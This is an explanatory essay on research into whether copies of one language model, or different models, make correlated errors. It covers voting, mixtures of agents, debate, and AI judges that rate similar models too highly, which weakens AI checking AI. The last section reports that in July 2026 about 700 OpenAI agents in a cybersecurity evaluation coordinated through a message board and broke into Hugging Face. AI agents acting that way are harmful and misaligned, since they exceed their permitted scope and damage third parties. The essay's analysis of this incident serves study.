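For the typical model, a team of thirty copies had 1.7% less error than a single agent, and the largest reduction for any model was 5.4%. If the answers to each question had been scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The copies did not have to influence each other to make similar errors. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the error that each question produced in every copy and allowed for differences between runs, teammates' remaining errors were essentially uncorrelated.

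The models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion weights, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning. The strongest current models might behave differently.

Repeated answers from one model can be more useful when a question has an exact answer. As *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains, a vote among many samples settles on the model's most common answer. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, voting helps, but at 40% it hurts. In a maths problem, 40% may be enough, because the wrong answers can be spread over many numbers. Voting among copies can therefore correct occasional slips, but not an error that the model makes most of the time.

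### Different models make many of the same mistakes

*The Pando Problem* describes leading models as similar in design and training, so we might expect their errors to overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked this in two large collections of multiple-choice results. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer, counting only questions that both got wrong.

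| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, after allowing for other features such as accuracy, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for two with the same base architecture. On Helm, the same-company difference was only about 2 points. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect extra similarity within model families in their smaller sample.

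Two models can also make nearly identical errors without any known connection. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models, which might have a common ancestor that neither company has disclosed.

More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. It starts from how often two models would agree by chance. If each is right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if they are independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the actual figure is 91%, they have half of the possible extra agreement:

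(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

The full measure used by Goel and colleagues also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers within each group. Mistakes were more similar among the more capable models.

A group of different models is not equivalent to a group of copies, even when the different models make overlapping choices. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms use language models to rank applicants and each interviews its top quarter. When the firms used different models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings were random and independent, only 0.3% would get none (0.75^20). Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job. If every firm used the same ranking, 75% of applicants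 would get no interviews.

### Does a panel beat its best member?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about how two pieces of text relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. Each of the three question sets had 1,000 questions, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers chose. On the main set, MNLI, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the formula above, nine such votes are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

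*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

| Test | Models voting | Majority correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
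| AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

These comparisons slightly favor the best single model over the panels, because the researchers identified that model from its results on the same questions. Someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best may still prefer a vote. People also disagree on some of Kohli's questions, so when all nine models depart from the human majority, they may share a reasonable reading of the text rather than a mistake.

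Correlated errors are even harder to interpret when models make forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But two forecasters will both miss badly when something unlikely happens, however different they are. If both gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would match perfectly. Surprising events, as well as similarities between the models, therefore contribute to the high correlations.

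### Hard questions or similar models?

Models may get the same questions wrong because those questions are hard or have a tempting wrong answer, not because the models have anything in common. Similarly, two unrelated students will both fail the hardest questions in an exam.

Differences in question difficulty can make unrelated models fail together much more often than their overall error rates suggest. Suppose every model answers the easy half of a test correctly and gets 40% of the hard half wrong, so each is wrong on 20% of all questions. If two models' errors on the hard questions are independent, both will be wrong on 8% of all questions (half of 0.4 × 0.4). Someone who ignored difficulty would expect 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and might conclude that the models were related.

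In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of data used in the two 2025 studies. They estimated each model's ability and each answer option's difficulty, then checked whether models agreed more than these estimates predicted. Much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than predicted.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the only evidence of a question's difficulty was how many models got it wrong. If every model in a sample fails a question because of something in their common training, this method will record the question as hard. OpenAI's models showed almost no extra agreement when Jo and colleagues included only those models, but the similarity appeared when they added models from other developers. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data can't show which explanation is right.

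The cause of shared errors matters little to anyone relying on a vote. In the example with easy and hard questions, a majority of three is wrong on 17.6% of all questions, even though the models are unconnected. That is much closer to the 20% error rate for agents that always err together than to the 10.4% for agents that err independently.

In the comparison with clones, errors are evidence about shared origin only if they come from common weights or training. The 15 models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study all overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this could come from similar training texts or from the way the questions were written. The gap between 0.906 for copies and 0.591 for different models is better evidence that weights matter, because both figures come from the same questions.

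### Does mixing models improve the result?

Early results favored teams of different models. In a method called Mixture-of-Agents, several models each write an answer, and another model combines them. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that using different models consistently gave better results than using copies of one model.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated this experiment with the same six models, then replaced their answers with six from the strongest model. The same model combined the answers in both cases. The score was the percentage of comparisons in which another AI model preferred the combined answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length. Combining answers from the six different models scored 59.1, and combining six answers from the strongest model scored 65.7.

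The likely reason is that the weaker models lowered the average quality of the answers in the mixture. The strongest model scored 53.1 on its own, while the other five scored between 25.4 and 43.9. The mixture still did better than any single answer, so combining answers helped.

Li and colleagues also tried three specialist models, one each for general knowledge, computer code and maths. On all three tasks, repeated answers from the relevant specialist beat each of 13 mixtures, though this requires knowing which specialist to use. When the researchers combined the three tasks into one test designed to suit mixtures, two of the mixtures did better, by 0.17% and 0.35%.

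To measure what diversity contributes, we need to compare models of similar quality. Fortuna and Bertalanič did this with the five models in their study that were closest in accuracy. A mixed team of five had 6.6% less error than the average of the five same-model teams, but it did not clearly beat the team made from the best of the five models.

They also calculated results for 4,928 mixtures of two to five models. Nearly all did better than the average of the teams made from copies of each member, typically by about 6%, but none did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Among the five-model mixtures, the team's error depended almost entirely on how accurate the members were (a correlation of 0.98) and hardly at all on how much their errors overlapped (−0.10). The models differed so much in accuracy that choosing better ones had a larger effect than choosing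 more different ones, so this result doesn't show that diversity is useless.

The results of mixed-model debate are similar. *PACE* (2026) re-examines a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which each step of a debate went at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. The mixed version beat the average of the two same-model versions with all four debate methods, and beat the better of the two with three of them. However, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 13 sets of questions in *M3MAD-Bench* and concluded that different models don't necessarily reason differently, and that combining them usually doesn't improve performance.

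On the other side, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reviews earlier work on debate and describes differences between models as the most consistently supported explanation for its gains. It also notes that debates among copies often do no better than a simple vote with the same amount of compute. These findings are compatible, because adding a different model may improve a debate among copies, while sampling the best model several times may work just as well.

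Differences in computing can also distort comparisons, since a team usually uses more of it than a single agent does. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the team's performance by the best that a single agent can achieve with the same resources. Suppose a team gets 80% of questions right, while one agent gets 70% with a single attempt and 82% with as much computing as the team. The ratio is 0.80 / 0.82, or about 0.98, so working as a team has gained nothing, even though the team scores 10 points higher than the agent's single attempt.

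### Agreement that comes from talking

Agents that share a channel may come to agree because of what they read there, whichever models they run on. Fortuna and Bertalanič let agents see their teammates' answers and revise their own over two more rounds. In teams of five copies of one model, disagreement fell by 93%. For most of the models, at least three of the five agents ended with exactly the same number on at least half the questions.

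Yet the error that the copies shared hardly changed, and after debate the team's error was only about 2% lower than a single agent's. In a second set of runs, agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much on the main set of questions, but they disagreed more than before. The small improvement therefore seems to have come from revising, while the agreement seems to have come from reading each other's answers.

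The researchers could not draw a conclusion about debate between different models because a software fault showed some agents the wrong numbers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) tested five models from different families on creative tasks. Ordinary debate produced better ideas than voting but less varied ones. Quality rose by more than five points on a 100-point scale in both sets of results, while the diversity score fell from 3.41 to 3.29 in one and from 2.89 to 2.63 in the other. A redesigned form of debate produced more variety than voting with the same models.

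Unrelated models can converge when they interact, so agreement in a swarm isn't by itself evidence that shared weights caused it. To separate the effects of shared weights from those of interaction, researchers need to record what each agent would do before it reads any messages.

### Can a copy check another copy's work?

A developer might ask one instance to write code and another to look for faults in it. If both have the same blind spots, the second may approve the mistakes that most need catching.

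Goel and colleagues tested a related situation in which nine models judged written answers from 39 candidate models. The judges had to decide whether each answer was correct without seeing the official solution. They gave higher scores to models whose answers on a separate multiple-choice version resembled their own. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because a capable judge will resemble other capable models. But similarity and score still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers allowed for each candidate's accuracy.

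In one example, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

This apparent favouritism towards relatives needn't involve any preference for them. A judge that believes a false statement will mark it as correct whoever wrote it, and similar models are more likely to have written it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models for this reason, especially models from the judge's own company. A judge that approves a similar model's mistake isn't helping anyone, unlike a zooid that works for its clone.

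Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones and found that the larger model improved more when the two had made different mistakes. The pattern was weaker but still present after they accounted for the gap in accuracy. A different model can add information even when it is weaker overall, provided the process uses that information.

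### Would copies cooperate more?

None of these results shows whether copies of one model are more willing to help each other than different models are. Two agents can make the same mistakes and still have opposing goals, as the two negotiators in the bicycle sale would.

A fair test has to separate the weights from everything else about an agent. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. Two agents can have the same weights and different harnesses, or the reverse.

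The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, models tested with both original and revised prompts had errors about 0.20 orders of magnitude smaller with the revised ones. Mixing the five models of similar accuracy reduced error by only about 0.14 orders of magnitude. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups of models, but researchers who changed the model and the prompt together could easily credit an improvement to the wrong one.

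What an agent is told about its partner is part of the prompt too. Imagine a game in which each of two agents can share its points or keep them. Both do better if both share than if both keep, but each does better still by keeping while the other shares. Researchers could vary the partner and the description of the partner separately, and count how often agents share. The percentages here are invented:

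| | Told that the partner is a copy | Told that the partner is a different model |
|---|---|---|
| The partner is a copy | 70% | 50% |
| The partner is a different model | 69% | 49% |

In this example, telling a model that its partner is a copy raises sharing by 20 points, while actually pairing it with a copy raises sharing by one point. If researchers tested only the top left and bottom right cells, they would see a 21-point difference and might attribute all of it to shared weights.

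Copies could also appear to cooperate simply because they make the same choices. Suppose each agent shares 60% of the time:

| Result | If they choose independently | If they always choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 36% | 60% |
| Both keep | 16% | 40% |
| One shares and the other keeps | 48% | 0% |

In the right-hand column, both copies share in far more cases and both refuse in more cases, although each copy shares no more often than before. Researchers would need to report how often each agent shares as well as how often both do, because the second figure can rise without the first.

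### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The totals alone don't show whether all the agents ran on one model. If they did, agents with the same weights acted differently, since about 500 did not join the attack. Those agents may have refused, been busy with something else, or never read the relevant messages, so their absence doesn't show that they had different goals.

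If the agents ran on several models, the split might partly reflect differences between those models. Either way, there was no comparable group of agents without a message board, and no group with a deliberately different mix of models. To separate the effects of weights and messages, investigators would need to compare agents that had the same instructions and had read the same posts, to see whether those on the same model were more likely to act alike.
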